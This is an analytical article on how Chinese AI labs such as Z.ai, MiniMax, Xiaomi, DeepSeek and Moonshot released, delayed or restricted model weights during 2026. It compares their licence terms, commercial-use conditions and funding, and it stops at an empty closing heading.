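The mistake was easy to make because, in the first days of April, several Chinese companies were selling new models whose weights nobody could download. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) named six: GLM-5.1, GLM-5-Turbo, GLM-5V-Turbo (a closed Z.ai model for writing code from images), Qwen3.6, MiniMax M2.7 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro. It suggested that the companies had come under pressure from regulators, had each decided that open flagship models were no longer profitable, or had coordinated.

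On 5 April, Z.ai was selling both GLM-5.1 and GLM-5-Turbo without having published the weights of either. Two days later, it published the weights of GLM-5.1 but not those of GLM-5-Turbo. Outcomes for the other models on the list also varied. Alibaba opened two smaller Qwen3.6 models and kept the larger ones closed, MiniMax published the weights of M2.7 after a delay, and Xiaomi opened a successor to its model on the list. So many releases in such a short time would be hard to reconcile with a general order to stop publishing weights.

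Missing weights alone don't show whether a release is delayed or closed, so a company's promises are more useful evidence. AI Productivity found the companies' statements "strikingly uniform", but they differed in important details. A week before GLM-5.1 went on sale, Zixuan Li, whom Sharma describes as Zhipu's global head, made a promise about that specific model, posting, "Don't panic. GLM-5.1 will be open source." AI Productivity's *Zhipu AI to Open-Source GLM-5.1 Model Weights on April 6-7* (2026) later gave a date, which Z.ai met. The company had made no comparable promise about Turbo.

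A promise to release weights is easy to check if it gives a date, whereas a company can say "soon" for months without clearly breaking its promise. The company's record is also useful evidence. Z.ai had published GLM-5's weights on launch day, eight weeks earlier, so there was good reason to believe its promise about GLM-5.1. Neither kind of evidence is proof, since a company can change its mind, but a reader using both on 5 April could have correctly told which Z.ai models would get open weights and which would stay closed.

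### Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro

The phone maker Xiaomi first listed an early version of MiMo-V2-Pro anonymously on OpenRouter, under the name Hunter Alpha. Xiaomi says this version topped the site's daily chart for several days and processed more than a trillion tokens. The company then launched MiMo-V2-Pro as its flagship model for agents. Like GLM-5-Turbo, it was aimed at OpenClaw users. For inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, Xiaomi charged $1.00 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens.

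Xiaomi kept V2-Pro's weights private. Luo Fuli, who leads its AI work, said the company intended to open a variant of the model but gave no date, according to the encyclopedia article *Xiaomi MiMo*. This was a weaker promise than Z.ai's, because "a variant" could have meant a much smaller model. Xiaomi's record was more encouraging, since it had released the weights of MiMo-V2-Flash under the MIT licence in December 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *MiMo* entry.

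In late April Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a newer generation that it had first offered as a public beta. The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks* reports that the Pro model has 1.02 trillion weights and an MIT licence. Xiaomi called V2.5-Pro its most powerful model to date, so its flagship was now open.

V2-Pro seems to have remained closed, so "delayed release" doesn't quite describe it. This hardly mattered to most users, who could download a better model by the end of April. It would matter to a company that had built a product on V2-Pro and wanted to run that exact model on its own servers. A count of closed models in May would still have included V2-Pro, although it was a poor guide to Xiaomi's policy at the time.

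### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai's later flagships followed the same launch order, with gaps of different lengths. The table lists the company's main language models of 2026 and the two Turbo variants. Z.ai's release list, *New Released*, leaves out both variants but includes minor models such as GLM-OCR, a document reader, and GLM-Image, an image generator.

| Model | On sale | Weights | Licence for the weights |
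|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 19 January | outside this comparison | |
| GLM-5 | 11 February | 11 February | MIT |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 15 March | closed | |
| GLM-5.1 | 27 March | 7 April | MIT |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 2 April | closed | |
| GLM-5.2 | by 16 June | 17 June | MIT |
| GLM-5.3 | mid-August | published, promised for two weeks after launch | Z.ai's own |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26 August | same week | MIT |
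| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | promised without a date | |

Z.ai first released GLM-5.2 to subscribers of the GLM Coding Plan, its paid service for programmers. *Zhipu AI Releases GLM-5.2 with 1M Token Context Window* (2026) reported on 16 June that the weights would come "soon", and Z.ai released them the next day. The Batch's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reported that the model ranked first among open models and third among all models then available on the Artificial Analysis index. On the model's download page, quoted by SemiAnalysis, Z.ai advertised it as "Pure Open", with an MIT licence and no regional limits.

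Z.ai became more cautious with GLM-5.3, which it launched in August. It had trained GLM-5.2 further without changing the underlying model, and the result was much better at finding and exploiting security holes. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai announced at launch that it would publish the weights two weeks later, after additional safety evaluation (TechNode, 2026). It had also stated the length of an earlier delay, but had not given a reason.

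During the wait, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion weights that also accepts images. It had already become popular on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha. The Batch's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its weights came out under the MIT licence while those of GLM-5.3 were still due. For a few days Z.ai therefore resembled Alibaba in April, with a small open model and a flagship available only as a service. GLM-5.3-Flash can also correct code based on what appears on screen. Z.ai had sold a closed model, GLM-5V-Turbo, for much the same work in the spring, less than five months before the open one came out.

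Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, and the model's download page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. Artificial Analysis gave the model 60 points, the same as Kimi K3 and three fewer than Claude Opus 5.

The licence had changed, however. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the terms, explains that users may still run, adapt and deploy the model, with one added condition. Businesses that offer the model as a service and earn, together with their affiliates, more than $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use.

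Very few companies are that large, and the clause would not apply to a hospital or a start-up. But those few include the biggest cloud providers, which many businesses rely on to run open models. Z.ai also decides what the review covers and how it works, so in practice it can probably keep a large host from offering the model. GLM-5.3 has open weights under a mildly restrictive licence. This was a real step back two months after "Pure Open", though a count of published weights would not show it.

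### GLM-5.4, still without weights

Z.ai released the weights of every flagship model from GLM-5 to GLM-5.3, never much more than two weeks after launch. ChinaTalk's description of the company's frontier models was wrong when it appeared and remained so through the summer. It was right that Z.ai had begun to reserve some things for paying customers. These were the Turbo variants and access to each new flagship in its first days or weeks.

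GLM-5.4 could still change this. Z.ai made it available to Coding Plan subscribers on 23 November. It is the company's first flagship with a looped design, which runs some of the model's layers several times over the same input to add depth without adding weights. Z.ai plans to publish the weights "responsibly after completing necessary safety hardening", according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.4*. The company gave no timeframe for the release, although it had given one of two weeks for GLM-5.3.

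Z.ai has kept one part of its plan by opening the GLM-5.4 API. Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported that the API would open once a safety assessment was complete, and IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) confirms that it opened on 2 December at the previous model's price. The weights had still not been released in early December, twelve days after launch. That delay is not a cause for concern, since GLM-5.1's weights took eleven days and Z.ai had planned on fourteen for GLM-5.3.

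Z.ai's record makes it more likely that the GLM-5.4 weights will be delayed than withheld, but this is less certain than it was for GLM-5.1 or GLM-5.3 because Z.ai has not given a release date. Yicai also reports that Z.ai will soon launch a significantly larger model. If that model goes on sale before the GLM-5.4 weights are out, Z.ai could keep its promise to release them and still be publishing only its second-best model.

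## MiniMax and the limits on commercial use

Z.ai's security review for GLM-5.3 affects only a few very large companies. In April 2026 MiniMax adopted a licence with a broader restriction for M2.7, then its newest language model. Anyone could download the weights, but all commercial users first needed MiniMax's written permission.

A ban on commercial use can keep a company from using a model even after it has downloaded the weights. A restricted licence doesn't technically prevent anyone from running the model, and a company that ignores the terms mainly risks a lawsuit. Private users can often take that risk, but a business with lawyers, auditors and investors usually can't.

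MiniMax published the weights of all the models in this table. Its terms for commercial users changed several times and in both directions.

| Model | Weights published | Terms for commercial users |
|---|---|---|
| Text-01 | January 2025 | permission needed above 100 million monthly users |
| M2 | October 2025 | MIT at first, "modified MIT" by late November |
| M2.1 | December 2025 | product must show the model's name |
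| M2.5 | February 2026 | product must show the model's name |
| M2.7 | April 2026 | written permission needed |
| M3 | June 2026 | notice to MiniMax, or permission above $20 million a year |
| H3 (video) | August 2026 | no use in the US, EU, UK or South Korea without a separate licence |

### From MIT to "modified MIT"

MiniMax first released M2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software as long as every copy includes the copyright notice and the licence text. The model card in MiniMax's *update README*, a record of an early change to the download page, gives the licence as "mit". MiniMax's *Update LICENSE* shows that the company had changed this to "modified-mit" by late November 2025.

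Moonshot had created a "modified MIT" licence for Kimi K2 in July 2025. The one paragraph it added, which Willison (2026) quotes, requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display "Kimi K2" in its user interface. MiniMax's version had no such threshold and required every commercial product to display the model's name, according to the text of *MiniMax MIT Variant 2025* in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences. The requirement involves no fee, but it shows customers and competitors which model a product is built on.

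M2.1 had the same condition, and Neward describes it as the only restriction on that model. M2.5 had a modified MIT licence, as MiniMax's own model card shows. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* (2026) and the European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* also list it as "Modified MIT", but The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises "intelligence too cheap to meter"* reports a plain MIT licence. Commercial users had to show the name "MiniMax M2.5", according to *MiniMax-M2.5 Released* (2026).

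M2.5 also had a second licence file, which most reports missed. ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Model License M2.5* allows free worldwide use and does not rule out commercial use, but it prohibits nine uses, including any military purpose and fully automated decisions that create a binding obligation. A bank that let M2.5 approve loans with no human involved would have complied with the modified MIT text but breached the second file. Anyone who breaks these terms can lose the licence and must then delete the model. M2.5 was somewhat less free than the label "modified MIT" suggested, though an ordinary software company could build a product on it without asking permission.

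Under MiniMax's licence for Text-01, which came before M2, nobody could use the model or its output to improve another large language model. Companies whose products already had more than 100 million monthly users when the model came out needed permission, which MiniMax could refuse for any reason. Users also had to display "Built with MiniMax AI". The terms for M2 were much looser, though MiniMax tightened them slightly within weeks.

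### The licence for M2.7

MiniMax at first sold M2.7 only as a service. It had published the weights by 13 April 2026, when Ryan Lee, who spoke for the company in its online forums, was defending the new licence on X.

M2.7's new licence begins like the MIT licence, but it lets people deal in the software "for non-commercial purposes" instead of "without restriction", and it replaces "sell copies" with "provide copies". It prohibits any commercial use without prior written authorisation, which a company has to request by email. A company that gets permission must also display "Built with MiniMax M2.7" on a website, in its product or in the documentation.

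Commercial use means any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The licence gives three examples:

- selling products or services that rely on the model;
- using an API to the model to support a commercial product or operation;
- deploying a fine-tuned version for a commercial purpose.

Commercial use of M2.7 requires permission at any scale, so a student who charges ten customers two dollars a month for an app that runs on the model needs the same permission as a bank.

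This definition left a common case unclear. On MiniMax's download page, a user asked whether someone who ran the model at home to write a commercial program would need permission. The program contains no part of the model, but it is written for a commercial purpose. MiniMax later added a clause on free uses, which appears in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*. It allows personal use, "including self-hosted deployment for coding", and non-commercial research by universities and non-profit organisations. BestHub, a Chinese technology blog, concluded that self-hosted coding remained free. That is right for a hobbyist, but probably wrong for a company whose employees write its products with M2.7, because the clause allows self-hosted coding only as a personal use.

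Some users feared much wider effects. One argued that if a volunteer used M2.7 to fix a bug in Linux, the free operating system, companies such as Google and Amazon would violate the licence by running the fix on their servers. This seems unlikely, because the licence covers the model and its "derivative works", and a few lines of repaired code are not obviously a derivative work of the model that suggested them. However, the licence doesn't mention the model's output, and MiniMax could have settled the question by adding a sentence about it.

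### The last-minute change and the MIT label

MiniMax had evidently prepared to release M2.7 on much the same terms as M2.5 and then changed its mind. Users who looked through the repository's change history found that, about six hours before the public release, it still held a licence they considered much more reasonable. The modified MIT text in ScanCode LicenseDB comes from an earlier version of the M2.7 repository and already has the name "MiniMax M2.7" filled in.

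crypto.jobs' *MiniMax Releases Competitive AI Model But Revises Commercial License Terms* (2026) places the change shortly after the weights came out. Both accounts are partly right, because MiniMax changed the text twice. It introduced the ban on commercial use just before the release, and afterwards, when users complained, added the list of free uses. The second change made the licence milder.

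M2.7's page still called the licence "modified MIT", which angered some users more than the terms themselves. In another discussion on MiniMax's download page, one user called the model proprietary code with viewable weights. Others saw no reason to complain about a free model that had cost millions of dollars to train. The critics replied that they objected only to calling a proprietary model open source. They were right about the term, since the standard definition rules out any licence that excludes business use. The MIT label was arguably worse than loosely calling the model "open source", because developers know what MIT allows and many would not read the licence itself.

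Lee accepted this point. He wrote that "modified MIT" had been a poor choice of words and that he had already changed it. He also said that people at MiniMax had disagreed about whether to publish M2.7 at all, and that the licence was the best result he could get. If so, the realistic alternative in April was a closed M2.7, not the plain MIT licence that some critics compared it with. Lee added that a backlash would make it harder for him to argue for the next release. Some users thanked him. Another replied that the text of a licence counts for more than one employee's assurances, since that employee might have no authority to interpret it.

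### Whether MiniMax reversed course before April

Reporters who described MiniMax on 2 April as a company that usually published its models were right about its record. M2, M2.1 and M2.5 all had open weights that companies could use commercially. MiniMax had tightened its terms only slightly, through the display condition of November 2025 and the list of prohibited uses added with M2.5 in February. The ban on commercial use came about ten days after those reports, and nothing suggests that MiniMax had already turned away from open models when they appeared.

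The only warning sign on 2 April was that MiniMax was selling M2.7 without having published its weights. It published them later, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.1. MiniMax's practice of eventually publishing weights therefore did not change in April, but most companies lost the right to use its newest model freely.

### MiniMax's defence of the new terms

Lee said MiniMax added the commercial clause because other companies were running its models badly and selling access to them under its name. Customers who found these copies poor blamed MiniMax, so the company wanted to know and approve the hosts that sold its models.

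Hosts can make a model worse if they round its weights too coarsely, which saves memory, or give it input in the wrong format. Lee gave no measurements, but figures for another company's model support his claim. Tool calls to Z.ai's GLM-5 failed far more often on some hosts than on others, although all had access to the same weights.

This may also have damaged MiniMax's reputation. A customer who sees "MiniMax M2.5" on a website and gets bad answers cannot easily tell whether the model or the host is at fault. MiniMax had made this problem worse by requiring in its licence that every commercial product display the name, even when the host ran the model badly.

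Requiring permission would only help against hosts that respect licences. Lee complained that some hosts swapped in a different model without telling customers, who got something that wasn't really MiniMax's. The M2.7 licence cannot bind a host that doesn't run M2.7, but trademark law can, because the host is misusing the name.

Several users suggested that MiniMax let anyone run the model but reserve its name for hosts that met a published standard. One proposed that the standard require at least eight bits per weight, the full context length and a minimum response speed. M2.5's second licence file withheld the right to use MiniMax's trademarks except where the licence required it, so the company already had part of the necessary text. To enforce such a rule, MiniMax would have to test hosts and sometimes take them to court, possibly in several countries. But a permission scheme needs much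 the same work, because a host can get permission and then lower the quality of its service.

The ban also covers companies that do not sell access to the model. A company that builds M2.7 into an accounting program needs permission, even though it is much less likely than a host to harm MiniMax's reputation. If quality was MiniMax's only concern, it could have limited the clause to hosts, as Moonshot later roughly did with Kimi K3.

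Lee said the licence was meant to balance open-source values with "business sustainability", so quality was not the only motive. BestHub points to the cheap coding subscriptions that Alibaba Cloud, Baidu Cloud and ByteDance's Volcano Engine had built on open models. Under an MIT licence, a cloud company could resell M2.7 at a low price and compete with MiniMax's own service without paying MiniMax anything. That competition explains a broad commercial ban better than degraded copies of the model do. The quality problem was probably real, but a trademark rule with a public standard would have solved most of it without restricting ordinary businesses.

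### M3 and the return of small businesses

M3, released in June, is a larger model that accepts text, images and video and produces text. According to NVIDIA (2026), it has 428 billion weights, about 22 billion of them active for each token, and became available to download on 7 June under a non-commercial licence.

The licence file itself is more permissive. The opening sentence of MiniMax's "Community License" still grants rights "for non-commercial purposes", as M2.7's did, which probably explains NVIDIA's description. The next part allows commercial use if the user displays "Built with MiniMax M3" and contacts the company. If the products that use M3 bring in no more than $20 million a year, one email to notify MiniMax is enough. Above that, the user needs written authorisation in advance. SemiAnalysis interprets the terms the same way in *MiniMax M3*.

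Only having to give notice helps a small company a lot, because it can start selling the same day. MiniMax can take weeks over a request for permission, or turn it down. The $20 million limit applies to revenue from the products that contain the model, so a car maker with billions in total revenue could use M3 in a small paid app and still only have to send an email.

These terms are harder to defend on quality grounds than M2.7's were, because a small host that runs M3 carelessly can now sell access after sending one email, although MiniMax at least learns that the host exists. The company kept a say over the products that earn the most, and perhaps a fee from them. Users liked the change, and one asked Lee to apply the M3 licence to M2.7 as well, calling it "a great license". M3 is still not open source, because its licence sets a revenue limit and prohibits some uses, including military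 work.

### H3 and the excluded territories

MiniMax restricted where people could use the weights of its video model H3. In *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, a discussion on the download page, Shinku quotes the licence, which defines "Excluded Territories" as the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. People there need a separate licence to run or modify the model. According to Atlas Cloud (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, the licence also prohibits using H3's output outside the permitted territory.

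MiniMax explains the exclusion in its *Q&A About License*. For the US, it cites a copyright lawsuit with major Hollywood studios over AI-generated video. For the other three territories, it refers more generally to changing rules on copyright, people's likenesses and content safety. The company says it could wait until the law was clear everywhere or release the model now without some regions, and that the exclusion means "not yet".

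The API for H3 is available worldwide, including in the excluded territories. MiniMax says it can filter requests and block abuse on the API, which runs on its own machines, but has no control over weights that others have downloaded. This distinction is coherent, and MiniMax's treatment of M3 is consistent with it. M3 produces only text, and MiniMax helps European customers use it. The company's *Terms & Policy* page links to a summary of M3's training data, published under the EU's AI Act for customers who want to deploy the model in the EU.

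The way MiniMax grants exceptions fits that reasoning less well. According to the official explanation, MiniMax reviews how an applicant plans to deploy H3 and grants a licence once it has confirmed suitable safeguards. But when a user asked what a hobbyist would have to demonstrate, Lee replied that applicants would get access automatically. If that is true, the form gives MiniMax a record of who promised to use H3 responsibly, which may be useful in court, but it does little to prevent misuse. The form also required a company name, so it wasn't clear how an individual should fill it in.

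Several users felt misled because MiniMax had promoted H3 as an open-weight release. One developer objected that a substantial part of the open-model community lived in the four excluded territories. H3's weights are open in the sense that anyone can download them, and a developer in Japan or Brazil gains a good deal from that. But until it obtains a licence, a law-abiding company in Germany or the US gains little more from H3 than it would from a closed model.

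By September Comfy, which makes a popular program for generating images and video, was selling these licences. Its *MiniMax commercial licensing* describes it as the only official reseller of commercial licences for MiniMax's video, audio and music models. Comfy offers a fixed monthly licence for professionals and yearly contracts for larger customers, but publishes no prices. Companies with less than $20 million in yearly revenue pay nothing for the music model, Music 3. For Music 3 the limit applies to the whole company's revenue, so the car maker that could put M3 in a small app by sending one email would need permission.

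### One company under seven licences

A made-up company in Germany sells a coding assistant with 2 million monthly users. The company earns $5 million a month, or $60 million a year, all from this product. It wants to run a downloaded model on its own servers.

| Model or licence | Permission needed | Model's name must appear |
|---|---|---|
| any model under plain MIT | no | no |
| Kimi K2 | no | no |
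| Kimi K3 | probably not | no |
| MiniMax M2.7 | yes | yes |
| MiniMax M3 | yes | yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | yes | no |
| MiniMax H3, for video | yes | depends on the separate licence |

Under the plain MIT licence, the company only has to keep the copyright notice and licence text with any copies it passes on. Kimi K2's licence adds no further requirements for this company, because its 2 million users and $5 million in monthly revenue are far below Moonshot's limits of 100 million and $20 million.

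For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI kept the display rule with the same limits but added a condition for "Model as a Service" businesses, which sell access to the model itself. Such a business needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in combined revenue, from any source, in any twelve months. The German company sells a finished assistant, so it probably falls outside the clause. If it also let customers send their own requests to K3 through an API, it would need an agreement even if the API earned very little, because the assistant alone brings in three times the limit.

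With M2.7 the figures don't matter. Because the assistant is a paid product that relies on the model, the company must get MiniMax's written permission, even for its first paying customer, and display "Built with MiniMax M2.7". Lee said that companies would not necessarily have to pay, but the company cannot know its costs until MiniMax answers. The company would be wise to ask before it builds the product around M2.7, because its negotiating position will be weaker afterwards.

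M3 leads to the same result, but this time because the assistant earns three times the $20 million annual limit. A competitor earning $1.5 million a month, or $18 million a year, would be under the limit and would only have to display the name and send one email.

Alibaba's terms for Qwen3.8-Max target this kind of company. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that businesses selling access to the model or an "AI work assistant" need a separate licence if they earn more than $50 million in any twelve months. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* confirms that this includes coding assistants, and adds that companies above the same limits as Moonshot's must display the model's name. At $5 million a month, the company reaches $50 million after ten months and needs the licence from the eleventh, but it is below the limits for displaying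 the name.

Alibaba later wrote a stricter licence for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its clause on work assistants applies regardless of revenue, so even a new coding start-up needs permission, though companies can use the model internally without permission. The licence lists Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples of work assistants and exempts tools such as a shopping assistant. The companies most likely to compete with those two products therefore need Alibaba's permission. The German company could avoid these restrictions by using the somewhat weaker Qwen3.8-27B, which is under Apache 2.0.

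The German company could also rent M2.7, M3 or Qwen3.8-Max from their developers, or from a host that has its own agreement with them. One user on the M2.7 page believed that Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 this way, through the hosting company Fireworks. Renting would spare the German company a negotiation, but its customers' code would leave its servers, which may be what it wanted to avoid by downloading a model.

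Suppose the company wants to run H3 for a new feature that turns a description of a program into a short tutorial video. Its size is again irrelevant, because Germany is in the EU, which is an excluded territory. The company has to apply to MiniMax or buy a licence through Comfy. Renting a server in Singapore would not change this, since its German customers would still be using the videos in the EU. If the company pays for MiniMax's API instead, it can offer them videos from the same model under the API's terms.

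## DeepSeek and Moonshot, which kept publishing weights

On 2 April 2026, the day Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus, Ding wrote for Bloomberg that closed models ran counter to the "typical practice" of many Chinese developers, and named MiniMax and DeepSeek as examples. The financial news site Benzinga repeated the description the same day.

The statement that a company typically opens its models describes its record and doesn't commit the company to anything. One closed model would not make the statement false, since a company that publishes nine models out of ten still typically publishes them. It would have been false if DeepSeek had already been keeping its best models closed, as Alibaba had with its Max models. After a run of closed flagships following April, it would still have been correct about the past but useless as a forecast.

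Ding also said that these companies open their models "to promote usage and adoption". This motive is harder to check, because a company can publish weights for several reasons at once. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot published its flagships throughout 2026, but it had much less money of its own.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights published | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 20 April | about 1 trillion |
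| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April | 24 April | 1.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 April | 24 April | 284 billion |
| Kimi K2.7-Code | 12 June | 12 June | 1 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 2.8 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 31 July | by 12 August | update of V4-Flash |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 12 August | 13 August | 1.7 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | mid-October | by 20 October | 552 billion |
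| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | by 5 November | 2.8 trillion |

### DeepSeek V4

By early April, DeepSeek had released all its models since R1 openly under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Thorbecke, in the Taipei Times, still called its next release "the next real test" of whether DeepSeek meant to preserve the open tradition or speed up its decline. She expected Chinese developers to mix open and closed releases rather than abandon open models.

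DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April in two sizes, both of which can take in a million tokens. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion. DeepSeek opened the API and published the weights the same day, again under the MIT licence, and described both models in a technical report. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, thought Pro was the largest open-weight model so far, at more than twice the size of DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2.

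DeepSeek clearly answered Thorbecke's question by publishing the weights of both Flash and Pro. It could have published Flash and sold Pro only as a service, as Alibaba was doing with its larger models that same week. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2026) claimed that Pro had more world knowledge than any other open model and trailed only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

DeepSeek also charged little for the hosted version. At launch, V4-Pro cost $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, according to NeuronFeed. Z.ai was charging $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.1, a model less than half the size of V4-Pro. Flash started at 0.2 yuan, about three US cents, per million tokens of input that the service had already processed and stored, Song reports in *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system*. These prices left third-party hosts little room to undercut DeepSeek when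 offering its models.

### The later V4 models and what stayed closed

DeepSeek updated Flash at the end of July. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, cite Artificial Analysis scores that put the new version one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Flash cost 60% less per task than Luna, even though OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%.

DeepSeek released the update to Pro on 12 August through the API only, with no obvious announcement. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, Willison (2026) could not confirm that the weights would follow but thought it likely, because DeepSeek had published the earlier V4 models. The weights appeared on Hugging Face the next day under the MIT licence, according to NVIDIA (2026). DeepSeek's newest flagship was therefore a closed model for about a day, and a list compiled that day would have misled readers in the same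 way as the lists of early April.

In October DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, which is about twice the size of the first Flash and also accepts images. It kept the MIT licence. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, found this notable while other developers' licences were becoming more restrictive.

DeepSeek had always kept the software that runs its models for paying customers private. Such software matters commercially because two companies with the same weights can have very different costs. On 20 October DeepSeek opened this software too, under the name DeepInfer. Brand and Lambert write that no leading developer had shared such tools before. They expected hosts to adopt the tools quickly and to cut prices or earn more.

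DeepSeek added a version for Huawei's Ascend chips on 2 December, but several components of the full online service were not yet entirely public, according to the researcher Zhong Xinlong, quoted in 崔 (2026), *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？*. One of them is a cache that stores earlier calculations so that other machines can reuse them. DeepSeek reported that 97.2% of the input to its Ascend service came from the cache, so a host without an equally good one would probably pay more to run the same model. This is a much smaller omission than Alibaba's removal of image input from Qwen3.8-Max, since it affects the cost of running the model but not what the model can do.

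The description of 2 April therefore held for DeepSeek through the rest of the year. It may not hold indefinitely, because in December DeepSeek published a risk policy that makes releasing its strongest future weights conditional on safety tests (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

### Who paid for DeepSeek

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, helped set up. Liang's principle had been "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", in the translation by Sinocism (2026). DeepSeek therefore had no outside shareholders who could object to it giving away its best model when V4 came out, whereas Z.ai and MiniMax, already listed in Hong Kong, had thousands who could object to such a release.

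Liang gave up the principle in June, but on favourable terms. He personally put in 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) raised in the first round, twice as much as Tencent. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) reports that the deal used instruments designed to keep him in control. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Liang also told investors in at least one meeting that DeepSeek would keep developing open models. At least some of the new shareholders therefore knew of this plan when they invested.

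According to the same report, Liang suspended a second round in July, partly because he was angry that comments to investors had leaked. The round later went ahead at 105.5 billion yuan. State investors supplied about 27% of it, up from 2% of the first, as 杨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*.

In a transcript of the leaked meeting, translated by Momentum Works and not confirmed by Liang, he hopes for a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026 and says DeepSeek could live off API sales if technical progress stopped. That revenue would be small compared with the roughly $23 billion raised in the two rounds. For now, DeepSeek can pay for research with its owners' money and does not need each model to earn back its cost.

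DeepSeek faces less pressure, but it still faces some. The company has begun to prepare for a stock-market listing, and public shareholders may be less patient than a founder with a hedge fund. Outside money has had no visible effect on its releases so far. After the first funding round closed, DeepSeek published the August and October models on the same terms as before. As of early December, it had not released a new flagship since the second round, so it is too early to tell whether the larger and more varied group of investors will make a difference.

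### Moonshot's flagships

Moonshot depends on investors who expect a return and plans to list in Hong Kong, whereas DeepSeek is backed by a hedge fund. If financial pressure alone made companies close their models, Moonshot should have closed its models well before DeepSeek.

Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, the day Alibaba previewed the closed Qwen3.6-Max. K2.6 has about a trillion weights, and Moonshot said that it outperformed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on several tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026). Alibaba was one of Moonshot's investors. It had also invested in Z.ai, Fortune (2025) reported.

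The next release, K2.7-Code, is in some ways stronger evidence. Crypto Briefing's *Moonshot AI Ships Kimi K2.7-Code* reports that Moonshot tuned the model for programming and published the weights on 12 June. It was the fifth model in the K2 line in less than a year, after K2.5 in January and K2.6 in April. Z.ai had kept its own specialised variant, GLM-5-Turbo, closed. Moonshot published K2.7-Code even though it had much the same reason to withhold it, since many developers expected to make money from programming.

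K3 was almost three times as large as K2.6. Moonshot's blog dates the launch to 16 July, according to SemiAnalysis, although some reports give the 17th. On launch day the company promised to release the weights by 27 July, and it did. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which works out at about four and a half bits per weight and is still far too big for an ordinary computer. Moonshot also released a detailed technical report and three of the tools it had used for training with the weights, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

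Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were out. Moonshot kept K3's basic design but used far more computing in the later stages of training. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on programming tasks done through a command line, Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

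Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points at launch, three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. K3 had scored 60 in the summer, so the index had presumably become harder. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight or soon-to-be-open model had come so close to the best closed models. The hosted version was no longer especially cheap, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. It cost half as much as Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

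Moonshot became more guarded over the year. It published K2.6's weights at launch, but withheld K3's for eleven days and K3.1 Pro's for about twelve. It also tightened its licence for large hosts with K3. Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed hacking-related data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights. But unlike Alibaba in November, Moonshot still published its best model.

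### Conviction, marketing or a challenger's tactic

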